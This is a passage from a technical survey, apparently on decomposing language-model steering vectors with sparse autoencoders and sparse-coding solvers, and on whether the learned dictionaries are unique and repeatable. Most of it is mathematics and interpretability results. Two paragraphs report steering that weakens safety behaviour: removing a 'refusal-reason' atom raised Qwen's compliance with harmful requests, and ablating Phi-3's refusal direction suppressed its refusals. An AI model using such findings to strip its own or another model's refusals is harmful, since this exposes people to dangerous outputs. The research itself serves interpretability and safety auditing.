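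AbsTopK does not fix the bias problem either. Zhu and colleagues' encoder still adds a bias to the scores, so a zero vector would get a nonempty code unless the bias were zero. One would have to subtract codes as before, or encode v with all biases removed. Without biases, AbsTopK gives the zero vector an empty code and gives −v the opposite code to v, as one would want for a direction. The code may still reconstruct v poorly.

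The evidence on reconstruction is mixed. Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs on four language models and found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at most sparsity levels. Nelson and colleagues found that AbsTopK had 30 to 40 percent less error than TopK on artificial data but did worse on activations from a language model and a vision model. They suggest that differences in training may explain the conflict. Their AbsTopK dictionaries were also more stable across runs.

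### Training an autoencoder on differences

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) change the training data instead. They match each activation from a positive set of responses with a similar one from a negative set, and train a small SAE on the differences. The SAE has 16 atoms, about four of them active at a time, and no decoder bias. Its encoder does have a bias, but training now fits that bias to differences, so v is no longer an unfamiliar kind of input.

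Coefficients are still nonnegative, but this matters less here because an atom learned from differences can itself represent "more of this and less of that". For a direction from safe to unsafe responses, the SAE found atoms for hacking and explosives, but also atoms for calling a request illegal. Hiramatsu and colleagues tested whether these last atoms worked against the rest of the vector by removing one from the mean difference. When steering at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the score on a benchmark of compliance with harmful requests from 0.057 to 0.352. At another Qwen layer and at two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were at most 0.07.

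With only 16 atoms in a space of thousands of dimensions, the atoms are almost certainly linearly independent, in which case any vector they can reconstruct exactly has only one code. However, the dictionary is specific to one pair of datasets, so each new pair requires interpreting new atoms. Language-model judges kept only two to seven of the 16 as relevant, distinct and accurately labelled.

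## Computing the sparse code with pursuit and convex methods

Subtracting codes doesn't work for a steering vector found by gradient descent. The alternative is to discard the encoder, keep the dictionary, and search for a code that fits v itself. This search needs no bias and can use negative coefficients. Finding the best code with k atoms is NP-hard for an arbitrary dictionary, as Tropp notes in *Greed is Good* (2004), so practical methods approximate the search. Greedy methods pick atoms one at a time, while convex methods minimise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero coefficients. When several codes fit v equally well, the choice of method can determine which one the auditor sees.

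### Picking atoms one at a time

Matching pursuit starts with an empty code, so the residual r is v itself. It then repeats two steps:

1. Take the dot product of r with every atom, and choose the atom for which it is largest in absolute value.
2. Add that dot product to the atom's coefficient, and subtract the same multiple of the atom from r.

Matching pursuit stops after k steps, or once the residual r is short enough. Step 2 never revises earlier coefficients, even though adding an atom that overlaps the earlier ones changes their best values. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) therefore refits all the coefficients by least squares after each choice. This leaves r perpendicular to every chosen atom, so OMP never picks the same atom twice.

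In the three-atom dictionary, v = (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 with formality (e₁), 1 with politeness (e₂) and 2.12 with customer-service tone (f). OMP picks f first, which leaves the residual (0.5, −0.5). Its dot products with e₁ and e₂ are 0.5 and −0.5, which tie in absolute value. Picking e₁ gives e₁ + √2f, and picking e₂ gives 2√2f − e₂. The order in which a program stores the atoms may break the tie, and so determine whether the auditor reads about a rise in formality or a fall in politeness. OMP cannot return 2e₁ + e₂, because it picks f first and never drops an atom. Plain matching pursuit starts the same way, but after two steps it still misses 5 percent of the squared length. A third step makes the fit exact but uses all three atoms.

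Gradient pursuit chooses atoms as OMP does, but replaces the full refit with a single gradient step, which is better suited to the hardware that runs language models. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind adapted it for SAEs in 2024, in the same progress update as Conmy and Nanda's steering experiments. Smith's version forbids negative coefficients, so it breaks the tie in the example by choosing e₁ over e₂, which would need a negative coefficient. For steering vectors, an auditor needs a version that allows both signs.

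### Minimising the total size of the coefficients

Basis pursuit looks for the exact code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients:

minimise Σ |zᵢ| subject to Dz = v

The sum of the coefficients' absolute values is a convex function, unlike the number of nonzero coefficients, so a computer can minimise it efficiently. For (2, 1), the sum is 3 for 2e₁ + e₂, 2.41 for e₁ + √2f and 3.83 for 2√2f − e₂. Basis pursuit returns e₁ + √2f because it has the smallest sum.

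The methods can return different codes for the same direction. The direction (3, 1) is closer to e₁ than to f, so OMP picks e₁ first, then e₂, and returns 3e₁ + e₂. Basis pursuit returns 2e₁ + √2f because those coefficients add up to 3.41, while those in OMP's code add up to 4. Both codes are exact and have two atoms, but an auditor using OMP would report a rise in politeness, while one using basis pursuit would report a rise in customer-service tone.

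For directions that no short code fits exactly, the lasso trades the sum against the error:

minimise ½‖v − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

A common way to solve this problem is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). Each step adjusts z to reduce the error, then moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, setting those within that amount of zero to exactly zero. FISTA is a faster version.

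The penalty also shrinks the nonzero coefficients. With λ = 0.5, the lasso code for (2, 1) is 0.71e₁ + 1.12f, while the exact code is e₁ + 1.41f. An auditor who reads the coefficients as amounts would understate both. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Beyond SAEs* by keeping the atoms that FISTA selects and refitting their coefficients without the penalty.

Rajaram and colleagues took another approach with their image steering vectors, giving every atom a coefficient and an on/off mask. The number of masks that are on changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. They therefore drew the masks at random and adjusted the probabilities to minimise one minus the cosine similarity with v, plus λ times the expected share of masks that are on. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this objective does not determine the overall scale of the code.

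### Tropp's exact recovery condition

Suppose v has an exact code with support S, made of k linearly independent atoms. Take any atom a outside S and find its best approximation by the atoms in S, Σ cᵢdᵢ. Tropp's exact recovery condition is that

Σ |cᵢ| < 1 for every atom a outside S

If it holds, this is the sparsest code for v, no other code is as sparse, and both OMP and basis pursuit find it.

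The proof for OMP uses the residual r, which is a combination of atoms in S as long as OMP has chosen only atoms from S. The part of a that S cannot approximate is perpendicular to r, so a · r = Σ cᵢ(dᵢ · r). This is at most Σ|cᵢ| times the largest |dᵢ · r|. If Σ|cᵢ| is below 1, some atom in S therefore has a larger dot product with r than a does, and OMP picks from S again. After k steps it has all of S. For basis pursuit, replacing each atom outside S in a competing code with its approximation gives the original code. Each replacement lowers the sum of absolute coefficients, so the competing code's sum must have been larger.

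Mutual coherence gives a version that covers all supports of size k at once. The sum Σ|cᵢ| is at most kμ/(1 − (k − 1)μ), which is below 1 exactly when

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

This is the same inequality that guarantees uniqueness, so whenever the coherence bound proves that a code is unique, it also proves that two efficient methods will find it. However, this recovery guarantee has the same limits as the uniqueness guarantee.

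The condition for a particular support is less strict, and an auditor can check it once a search has proposed a code. The check requires solving one small least-squares problem per atom, which is far easier than computing the spark. In the three-atom dictionary, the condition fails for e₁ and e₂ because f = 0.71e₁ + 0.71e₂, and the coefficients add up to 1.41, which is above the limit of 1. In a random dictionary with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, I estimate that the sum for an average outside atom is about 0.3 when the support has ten atoms and 1.2 when it has 40, so the condition typically holds at ten and fails at 40. In a trained dictionary, a support atom may also have a near-duplicate with a cosine of 0.97, which alone brings the sum to about 0.97. Small overlaps with the other support atoms can then push it over 1.

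Tropp proves that if codes of k atoms are unique but the condition fails for some support, then OMP gets at least one direction with that support wrong, counting ties as failures. Searches for other directions may still succeed. OMP can therefore miss a 40-atom code even when that code is unique, as it probably is in most dictionaries.

Tropp also covers directions that no short code fits exactly. If each atom's absolute cosines with any k other atoms add up to at most 1/3, the squared error of OMP's k-atom code is at most 1 + 6k times that of the best k-atom code, or 61 times for ten atoms. As long as OMP's current squared error is more than 61 times that of the best ten-atom code, the next atom it picks also belongs to that code. At the start the residual is v itself, so this guarantees the first atom only if the best code's squared error is less than 1.6 percent of v's squared length.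 Real codes usually have far larger errors. The theorem doesn't cover those codes, but it suggests that the atoms OMP picks early, while the residual is still long, are the most trustworthy.

### Replacing the encoder on ordinary activations

Most comparisons between encoders and searches use activations, where both apply. Smith called the search inference-time optimisation and used it mainly to judge a dictionary separately from its encoder. For SAEs trained on a one-layer model, gradient pursuit preserved the model's predictions better than the encoder at the same number of atoms. A random dictionary of the same size did very poorly. The best dictionary came from an SAE that used about 99 atoms per activation, even when the search was allowed far fewer.

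Gradient pursuit also usually chose different atoms from the encoder. Smith plotted the two methods' coefficients for one interpretable feature, in an SAE with about 40 active atoms. The coefficients were highly correlated where the feature was strong but barely correlated where it was weak. Smith was unsure whether the weak coefficients were noise or real but faint features. Part of the difference may come from the methods, because encoders produce many tiny coefficients, while gradient pursuit tends to give an atom a sizeable coefficient or none. One feature is a small sample, but the result fits the earlier finding that the largest terms in a code are the most reliable.

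O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a fixed encoder must sometimes give a worse code than the best one a separate search for each input could find. This difference is called the amortisation gap. Suppose an encoder with weights W and the ReLU rule recovered every nonnegative code of one or two atoms. Let Sᵢⱼ be the score of atom j when atom i alone is present with coefficient 1. Recovery requires Sⱼⱼ = 1, and Sᵢⱼ ≤ 0 whenever i and j differ. When both atoms are present with coefficient 1, their scores add, so atom j scores 1 + Sᵢⱼ. This must equal 1, so Sᵢⱼ = 0. S is then the K-by-K identity matrix, which has rank K. But S is the transpose of WD, so its rank is at most d, which is smaller than K, and no such encoder can exist.

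The theorem shows that an encoder gets some codes wrong, but not how many or by how much. In a small artificial test with 16 known atoms in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that optimising each code separately gave the closest match to the true coefficients. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, add that an encoder adapts to the combinations of features in its training data and does worse on new combinations. A search depends only on the dictionary and the vector being decomposed, which is an advantage for steering vectors because they are unlike anything in the encoder's training data.

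A sparse code that fits an activation more closely may not explain it better. Smith reports that Anthropic's researchers chose SAEs over stronger methods partly because they worried that the stronger ones would find features the model does not use, since a model is unlikely to be able to run an iterative search on its own activations. Smith thinks this is less of a risk when the dictionary comes from an SAE and only the coefficients come from a search. O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to simple encoders too strict, because so much computation goes into producing each activation. They trained three dictionaries on GPT-2, each with a different method, and scored 500 features from each by how well a language model's description predicted where the feature was active. The median score was 0.83 with a two-layer encoder and about 0.6 with both an ordinary SAE and an iterative search.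 They suspect that poor training lowered the search's score. Since each method learned its own dictionary, the test does not show what happens when only the solver changes.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites a study of Pythia-160M in which Sun and colleagues found that searching for codes while keeping the dictionary fixed made atoms more selective for target concepts and generally improved interventions. But the review concludes that reconstruction, selectivity and the effects of interventions need not improve together.

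### A dictionary designed for recovery

Mendoza-Smith designed Expander SAEs to give a dictionary that meets recovery conditions. Each atom has only q nonzero coordinates, at fixed random positions, so different atoms mostly occupy different coordinates. Let ε be the largest share of nonzero entries lost to collisions, where atoms occupy the same coordinate, in any set of up to 2k atoms. Let β measure how uneven an atom's nonzero entries are, with β = 1 if they all have the same magnitude. Every k-atom code is unique if 2β²ε < 1. OMP finds it if β²ε(2k + 1) < 1, where ε now covers sets of up to k + 1 atoms.

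None of the trained models met either condition. Mendoza-Smith's main experiments used 512 dimensions and k = 64. With q = 50, 128 atoms have 6,400 nonzero entries across 512 coordinates, so ε is at least 0.92 and the uniqueness condition cannot hold. With q = 7, ε is at least 0.43, so the condition can hold only if the entries of every atom are nearly equal. The OMP condition is much stricter and allows atoms to lose less than 0.8 percent of their entries to collisions. In the trained model with q = 7, the atoms active on a typical token already lost 36 percent.

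The experiments are still useful for comparing solvers. On these dictionaries, OMP reduced the length of the residual by 15 to 25 percent compared with the encoder. Normalised iterative hard thresholding and CoSaMP improved on the encoder by less. Both usually do well on idealised problems, and Mendoza-Smith suggests that their performance drops more than OMP's when activations are not exactly sparse. On an ordinary SAE, OMP reduced the residual from 34 to 27 percent of the activation's length.

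OMP also changed which atoms appeared in the code. With q = 7, the encoder left a residual of 57 percent. Choosing the 64 atoms with the largest dot products all at once and refitting their coefficients left 55 percent, and about 82 percent of those atoms were also in the encoder's code. OMP, which chooses atoms one at a time, left 46 percent. Refitting gives the best coefficients for a given set of atoms, so the further improvement must have come from choosing different ones. OMP was 135 times slower than the encoder here, but it processed 13,000 tokens per second, so speed hardly matters to an auditor with a few directions to explain. *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses matching pursuit as the encoder during training, which changes the dictionary as well as the codes.

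### Searches applied to steering vectors

The methods agreed most clearly on Phi-3 Mini's refusal direction. After the researchers tuned λ so that two atoms remained, FISTA selected the same two as gradient pursuit and subtracting average codes. Removing the two-atom reconstruction from the model's activations suppressed refusal better than removing the original direction, without reducing the model's general knowledge. The researchers doubted that this result was robust, because it came from one model, 100 test prompts and one automated judge.

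The same study was less successful with sycophancy. Its vector came from multiple-choice questions, and gradient pursuit described it with three atoms. The first was active on answers, including some incorrect ones, the second on repeated phrases, and the third after multiple-choice answers. At least the third seems to reflect the prompt format more than sycophancy. The reconstructed vector steered Phi-3 less effectively than the original. For Gemma and Gemma 2, the researchers found no sparse combination that reproduced the effect of sycophancy steering. They had earlier tried gradient pursuit and its variants on vectors for simple tasks that a model infers from examples in its prompt, with some success but less than for refusal.

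Rajaram and colleagues found that random vectors needed many more atoms than their image steering vectors to reach the same accuracy. With 32,000 atoms in a few thousand dimensions, the dictionary might have approximated almost any vector just as well, so this is evidence that the steering vectors have some real relation to it. The signs of the coefficients also made sense, since atoms with positive coefficients were active on images of the class the vector steered towards, and atoms with negative coefficients were active on images of the class it steered away from. Neither result shows that the codes were unique, because a different set of related atoms could pass both tests.

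### What agreement between solvers shows

If two solvers return different codes that fit about equally well, v and the dictionary do not determine the explanation. Agreement makes a code less likely to be an artefact of one algorithm, especially when the algorithms differ as much as gradient pursuit and FISTA, but it does not show that the code is unique. For (2, 1), basis pursuit and a pursuit without negative coefficients both return e₁ + √2f, although 2e₁ + e₂ is just as sparse and fits just as well. The pursuit starts from dot products with v and basis pursuit penalises large coefficients, and here both rules favour f, which lies between e₁ and e₂.

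A more direct test is to remove one of the reported atoms from the dictionary and search again. If the new code fits almost as well, the data do not require that atom. In the example, searching again without f returns 2e₁ + e₂. For very short codes, an auditor can check every alternative. A dictionary of 50,000 atoms has 1.25 billion pairs, and three dot products determine how well each pair fits. Checking every pair against the refusal direction would show whether any other pair fits it as well as the two atoms that all three methods found.

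None of these tests can reveal an error in the dictionary, because every solver uses the same atoms. Choi and colleagues measured the effect of such errors on artificial activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features each. They trained SAEs, froze the dictionaries, and compared the encoder's coefficients with those from FISTA. They knew the true features, so they could also measure how close the learned atoms were to them.

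| SAE and number of atoms | Cosine between learned and true atoms | Correlation with true coefficients, encoder → FISTA | Variance explained, encoder → FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 → 0.975 | 66% → 89% |
| TopK, 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 → 0.947 | 81% → 92% |
| ReLU, 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 → 0.168 | 27% → 25% |
| TopK, 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 40% → 42% |

The search recovered most of what the encoder had missed when the dictionary was nearly right, but hardly helped when the dictionary was wrong. In the last row, FISTA fitted the activations slightly better, but its coefficients remained almost unrelated to the true ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues got the same result in their artificial tests. FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, but with an SAE's dictionary it could not make up for atoms that pointed in substantially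 wrong directions.

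## Whether training finds the same dictionary twice

The solvers in the last section use a fixed dictionary, but an SAE's dictionary comes from a training run that starts from random weights. If a second run on the same activations produced different atoms, an auditor could get a different explanation of the same direction even though the language model had not changed.

### What the uniqueness theorems require

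Suppose every activation is a combination of at most k atoms from an unknown dictionary of K atoms, and someone who sees only the activations finds another dictionary that also fits each of them with at most k atoms. The order and scale of the atoms don't affect the fit, so the activations can't determine them. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that, with enough varied samples, the two dictionaries must otherwise match, provided that k-atom codes in the true dictionary are unique.

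The proof is simple for k = 1. Each activation is then a multiple of one atom, so one example per atom gives K different lines through the origin. Another dictionary of K atoms that fits these examples needs an atom along each line, and no atom can lie along two lines, so its atoms are the original ones.

For k = 2, the activations that use atoms 1 and 2 fill a plane, and those that use atoms 2 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet in a line, which gives the direction of atom 2. Hillar and Sommer use a counting argument for the harder step, ruling out a rival dictionary that covers one plane with many different pairs of its own atoms. Each dictionary has C(K, k) possible supports, so among k·C(K, k) samples with the same true support, at least k must also share a support in the rival dictionary. The rival's atoms in that support must then span the same subspace as the true atoms. Repeating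 this for every support takes k·C(K, k)² samples.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved uniqueness in 2006 with only (k + 1)·C(K, k) samples, but they also assumed that the alternative dictionary has unique codes and that its codes are as varied as the true ones. Hillar and Sommer assume only the alternative dictionary's size and the sparsity of its codes.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extend the result to noisy data. If a rival dictionary fits every sample to within a small enough ε, its atoms differ from the true ones by at most a constant times ε. They also show that most supports need not occur, as long as each atom appears in the same number r of supports and is the only atom those r supports share. For example, 128 supports can be enough when there are 4,096 atoms and k = 64. If the atoms are arranged in a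 64-by-64 grid, the rows and columns can serve as the supports, because each atom is the only one that its row and column share.

Each support still needs more than (k − 1)·C(K, k) samples. For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, even the general version with the smallest requirement needs about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ samples, while Nelson and colleagues trained on 5 × 10⁸ tokens. These sample counts are sufficient but not necessary. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK SAE on 50,000 artificial samples, each combining three of 16 atoms in 8 dimensions. The SAE's atoms had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true ones, although Hillar and Sommer's formula requires 940,800 samples in that case.

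The guarantee also weakens when the rival dictionary has too many atoms. If it has x extra atoms, Garfinkle and Hillar guarantee recovery of only K − (r − 1)x true atoms. In the grid, r is 2, so each extra atom reduces the guarantee by one. But if the supports are runs of 40 neighbours in a circle of 4,096 atoms, r is 40, and 105 extra atoms reduce the guarantee to a single atom. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so we can't tell how many extra atoms a dictionary contains.

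The theorems apply to any two dictionaries that fit well enough, regardless of how they were found. So if two SAEs learn different dictionaries, at least one of the theorems' assumptions has failed. The fit may be too poor, the samples may be too uniform, the dictionary size may be wrong, or the activations may not be sparse sums at all.

### How many atoms reappear

SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn partly different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed. An algorithm then paired the atoms one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once with the decoder vectors and once with the encoder vectors. Paulo and Belrose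 counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this criterion, only 42 percent of atoms were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared.

Training more SAEs found more of the atoms, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the atoms in each appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap between SAEs fell when the dictionary was larger or more atoms were active at once, and rose with longer training.

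Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that good training can make an SAE's features consistent between runs, and that researchers should treat this consistency as a standard test. They measure it by matching features one-to-one between runs and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK SAEs on language-model activations score about 0.80.

The two results are compatible because an average cosine of 0.80 is consistent with different numbers of matching atoms. If every atom has a partner at 0.80, all of them pass a threshold of 0.7. If 60 percent have a perfect partner and 40 percent have a partner at 0.5, only 60 percent pass. The second case is closer to what Paulo and Belrose saw, since their cosines formed one cluster of close matches and another of poor ones.

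Dictionary size probably explains some of the remaining difference. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with only 4,096 atoms on Pythia-160M, the model Paulo and Belrose used, and got an average cosine of 0.813, though they used the residual stream rather than an MLP. Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 atoms on GPT-2's residual stream and found that an average atom reappeared in about 75 percent of other runs at a threshold of 0.7. The matching procedure matters much less. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, got nearly the same results when they matched each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary.

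The studies conflict over which type of SAE is more consistent. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with a penalty on coefficients than with TopK. In Song and colleagues' artificial test, TopK scored 0.97 against the true atoms and a standard SAE with a penalty scored 0.63. But that test used only 8 dimensions, where two unrelated random dictionaries of 16 atoms would score roughly 0.6, so the standard SAE had learned almost nothing. TopK was also given the true number of active atoms, which was an advantage. For language models, the GPT-2 comparison is better evidence, and it agrees with Delisle and Tan's finding that a penalty on coefficients made the most important atoms far more repeatable.

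Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Atoms in two Gemma Scope SAEs may therefore be similar because of the shared seed, and an auditor who wants to test seed dependence on Gemma 2 would have to train new SAEs.

### Which atoms reappear

An atom can have a clear label and still not reappear in another training run. One of Paulo and Belrose's atoms responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting which texts activate it, but the atom matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

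Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable atoms, which recurred in at least 95 percent of runs, with unstable atoms, which recurred in at most 5 percent. The unstable atoms were active less than half as often, so the researchers switched off four of them for every stable atom. Removing the stable atoms still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Of the labels for unstable atoms, 39 percent mentioned substrings of words, compared with 11 percent for stable atoms, whose labels more often described phrases and broader meanings.

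This is reassuring when an audit's largest terms are stable atoms, which an auditor can check by training a few more SAEs and looking in them for each atom in the support. It is less reassuring when fine-tuning changed something narrow, such as the response to one trigger string, because unstable atoms tend to describe such details.

Pooling runs can also produce a more repeatable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected atoms from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the ones that recurred most often. After brief training, this SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. But the training moved some atoms back towards less repeatable directions, which suggests these directions help reconstruction.

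### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Even if every run found the same dictionary, the runs could code the same activation differently. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen with a dictionary of k perpendicular atoms plus two more in the plane of two of them. Any vector in that plane is a weighted sum of either pair, so an encoder can switch from one pair to the other without changing the error or the number of atoms used. The three-atom dictionary has the same problem with (2, 1). The theorem doesn't show that trained SAEs resemble these dictionaries.

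Requiring the restricted isometry property, which makes codes unique for a fixed dictionary, could rule out this failure, but no one can check the property over all possible supports. Nelson and colleagues relax it to an approximate version (aRIP) that applies only to the combined supports of any two activations that actually occur. The atoms in each combined support must behave almost like perpendicular vectors.

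Their measure of aRIP for a set S of atoms is

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)², summed over all ordered pairs of different atoms in S

R is easy to compute, but it is an average, and the condition depends on the worst case. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, R is about 0.10. Making one pair nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.97, adds only 0.02 to R but raises the isometry constant δ to at least 0.97. A low R is therefore encouraging but doesn't establish that the condition holds.

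### The identifiability theorem

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if both meet these conditions:

- aRIP holds with some δ below 1.
- For each atom, two observed supports have only that atom in common, and for any two atoms, there are two disjoint supports that contain one each.
- For each observed support, the coefficients vary in all k dimensions, with a probability density that stays above some positive level on a region of nonzero volume.
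- The activations are bounded, and the coefficients are the best possible ones for the chosen atoms.
- The reconstruction error is below a stated limit on essentially every activation.

The second condition plays the same role as the row and column that meet in a single atom. The third replaces an original version that Nelson and colleagues found to be too weak when they formalised the proof in Lean, a proof checker, with help from GPT-6 Astra. The proof needs k varied samples that share a support in both SAEs, but the original condition guaranteed a shared support in only one.

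The limit on the error is the biggest obstacle to applying the theorem. It is

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

and ζ measures how varied the k samples are. Even in the best case, with perpendicular atoms (δ = 0) and the largest possible ζ, k = 40 requires a residual shorter than 0.7 percent of the longest activation. The TopK SAE for Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations of length one, which corresponds to a residual of about 41 percent. The value of ζ that the proof guarantees is also astronomically small, because it comes from the same kind of counting over all 10⁹⁶ supports. The theorem explains why agreement should improve as the error approaches zero, but it doesn't cover any of the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on real activations.

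### Agreement on Pythia-160M

Nelson and colleagues directly compared those SAEs across runs with different seeds. They matched the atoms of each pair of dictionaries, then compared the supports that the two SAEs gave to the same activation. They measured support overlap, which is the number of atoms in both supports divided by the number in at least one, for the SAE's own encoder and for OMP on the same dictionary.

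| SAE type | Average cosine between dictionaries | Support overlap, encoder | Support overlap, OMP | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.148 |

With 40 atoms per code, an overlap of 0.398 means that the two TopK SAEs shared about 23 atoms and each used about 17 that the other did not. With OMP they shared about 21. Two dictionaries can therefore have an average cosine above 0.8 and still give explanations that differ in almost half their terms.

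Allowing negative coefficients, as AbsTopK does, raised the agreement between encoders to about 31 of 40 atoms. Nelson and colleagues had expected an improvement, because AbsTopK doesn't need pairs of opposed atoms. The atoms that still differed mostly had small coefficients, and the AbsTopK codes from two runs differed by 21 percent of a typical code's length.

The iSAE ("identifiable SAE") adds R(S) to the training loss, which lowered R from 0.183 to 0.114. This raised OMP's overlap from 0.398 to 0.472, but the encoders agreed most with AbsTopK alone. An auditor who uses a search such as OMP to decompose a direction would therefore have some reason to prefer the iSAE. On DINOv2, a vision model, the iSAE had the most consistent encoders instead, and OMP was again less consistent than the encoder for every type of SAE.

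The iSAE-ME replaces the single-step encoder with a five-step one that revises its choice of atoms. On artificial data with 4,096 random atoms, it reached a support overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.113 for TopK, and its dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.999. The overlap fell to 0.873 when the true atoms were clustered. On Pythia-160M, the iSAE-ME reconstructed activations best, but its results were the least consistent between training runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, though they also consider that 4,096 atoms may be too few. The artificial data had exactly 4,096 atoms and no noise, so it met assumptions of the uniqueness theorems that real activations may not meet.

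All of these codes are for activations, and codes for a steering vector or a fine-tuning shift could agree more or less across runs.

### Overlapping features and dead atoms

Training may also leave many of a dictionary's atoms dead, meaning they are never active. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that overlap between features is a major cause. Overlap makes the best code very sensitive to small changes in the activation, so a one-step encoder has difficulty learning to produce it. Once an atom stops being active, it gets no further training signal.

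Chaudhry and colleagues made artificial data from 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, combining 16 atoms in each sample. Each atom mixed its own direction with one shared by all atoms. Every method worked reasonably well without the shared direction, but when the typical cosine between atoms was about 0.9, a TopK SAE left 97.7 percent of its learned atoms dead.

Their alternative adds two terms to the training loss. One is an ordinary coefficient penalty, weighted less for atoms that are often active. The other penalises the sum of squared coefficients. Suppose two atoms are identical and an activation contains 2 units of their direction. The coefficients could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or anything between, and the ordinary penalty is 2 in every case. The squared penalty is 4 for the first split and 2 for the second, so it makes the even split the only solution. The code is then unique, but only because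 of the penalty, since the activation contains no evidence that both atoms were present in equal amounts.

The new method reduced dead atoms to 40.9 percent on the artificial data. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 atoms and about 64 active, dead atoms fell from 80 to 45 percent, but the variance explained also fell, from 58 to 40 percent. The largest cosine between two atoms fell from 1.000 in the TopK dictionary to 0.862. The value of 1.000 means that at least two TopK atoms were virtually identical, so they could not be distinguished with any data.

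The comparison is somewhat unfair to TopK, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained every SAE without the extra loss term that normally revives dead atoms. The effect was also inconsistent on Pythia-70M. With about 16 active atoms, the new method left more atoms dead than TopK did (6.6 against 2.3 percent), but with about 32 it left fewer. They did not test whether separate runs find the same atoms, so the experiment shows that overlap can make training fail, but it does not show that fixing dead atoms makes dictionaries repeatable.

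### Proofs about the training process

The uniqueness theorems don't address whether gradient descent reaches a good solution. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between training runs to the many local optima of the training loss. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that one training method finds the true features. The method adjusts each atom's encoder bias during training so that the atom is active neither too often nor too rarely.

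The proof assumes that each activation is an exact sum of a few features with nonnegative coefficients, drawn at random. It allows more features than dimensions, but no residual and no curved or hierarchical features. Chen and colleagues also tested a refined version of the method, which assigns groups of atoms different target frequencies, on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They report that it matched the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and learned more consistent features than TopK. This consistency is evidence that the method is repeatable on Qwen, but the proof of correctness applies only if Qwen's activations fit its assumptions.

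Agreement between training runs doesn't show that the activations were in suitable coordinates, because many runs in the wrong coordinates could agree with one another. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained SAEs on artificial data in two coordinate systems that contained the same information. In one, some directions were up to 100 times longer than others, so errors along them counted up to 10,000 times as much. The learned features had an average cosine of 0.506 with the true ones in the stretched coordinates and 0.913 after the stretching was undone. But when Xiao and Wilson generated sparse features directly in the stretched coordinates, in a smaller test, undoing the stretching lowered recovery from 0.84 to 0.48. The better choice depends on which coordinates the features are sparse in, and this is unknown for a real model.

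### Learning a dictionary from shifts

The directions in an audit are differences, so another approach is to learn the dictionary from differences and require uniqueness only for them. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of texts. In one example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes three of the five concepts, and nobody needs to label which ones. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) encodes the difference between the two texts' activations and reconstructs it from the code, while a constraint limits the code's average size.

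Their theorem assumes that activations are a linear function of the underlying concepts, and that the directions of all the concepts that ever change are linearly independent, so there can't be more of these concepts than the space has dimensions. Because the atoms are independent, every vector has at most one code. But the rotation problem from the first section remains, since another set of independent atoms would fit the differences just as well.

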